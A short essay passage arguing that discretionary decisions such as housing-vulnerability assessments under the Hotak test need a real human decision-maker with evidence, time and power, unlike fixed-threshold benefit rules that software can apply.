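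Human judgment at the design stage may be enough for some decisions. If a benefit is available only to people with savings below a fixed amount, and their bank balances are not in dispute, software can apply the limit and an official has nothing left to judge. Vulnerability is different, because the officer has to consider all the man's circumstances together. Even if the designers thought hard about how much depression should usually count, they did so without reading his doctor's letter.

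Li and colleagues recognise that design isn't always enough. For decisions such as medical and judicial ones, they keep a final human signature where the rules require someone to answer for the result. They also say the person signing needs enough evidence, time and power to act. In the housing office, that person would also need to know the *Hotak* test and apply it to the man's file, even if the supplier had updated the tool the day after the ruling.
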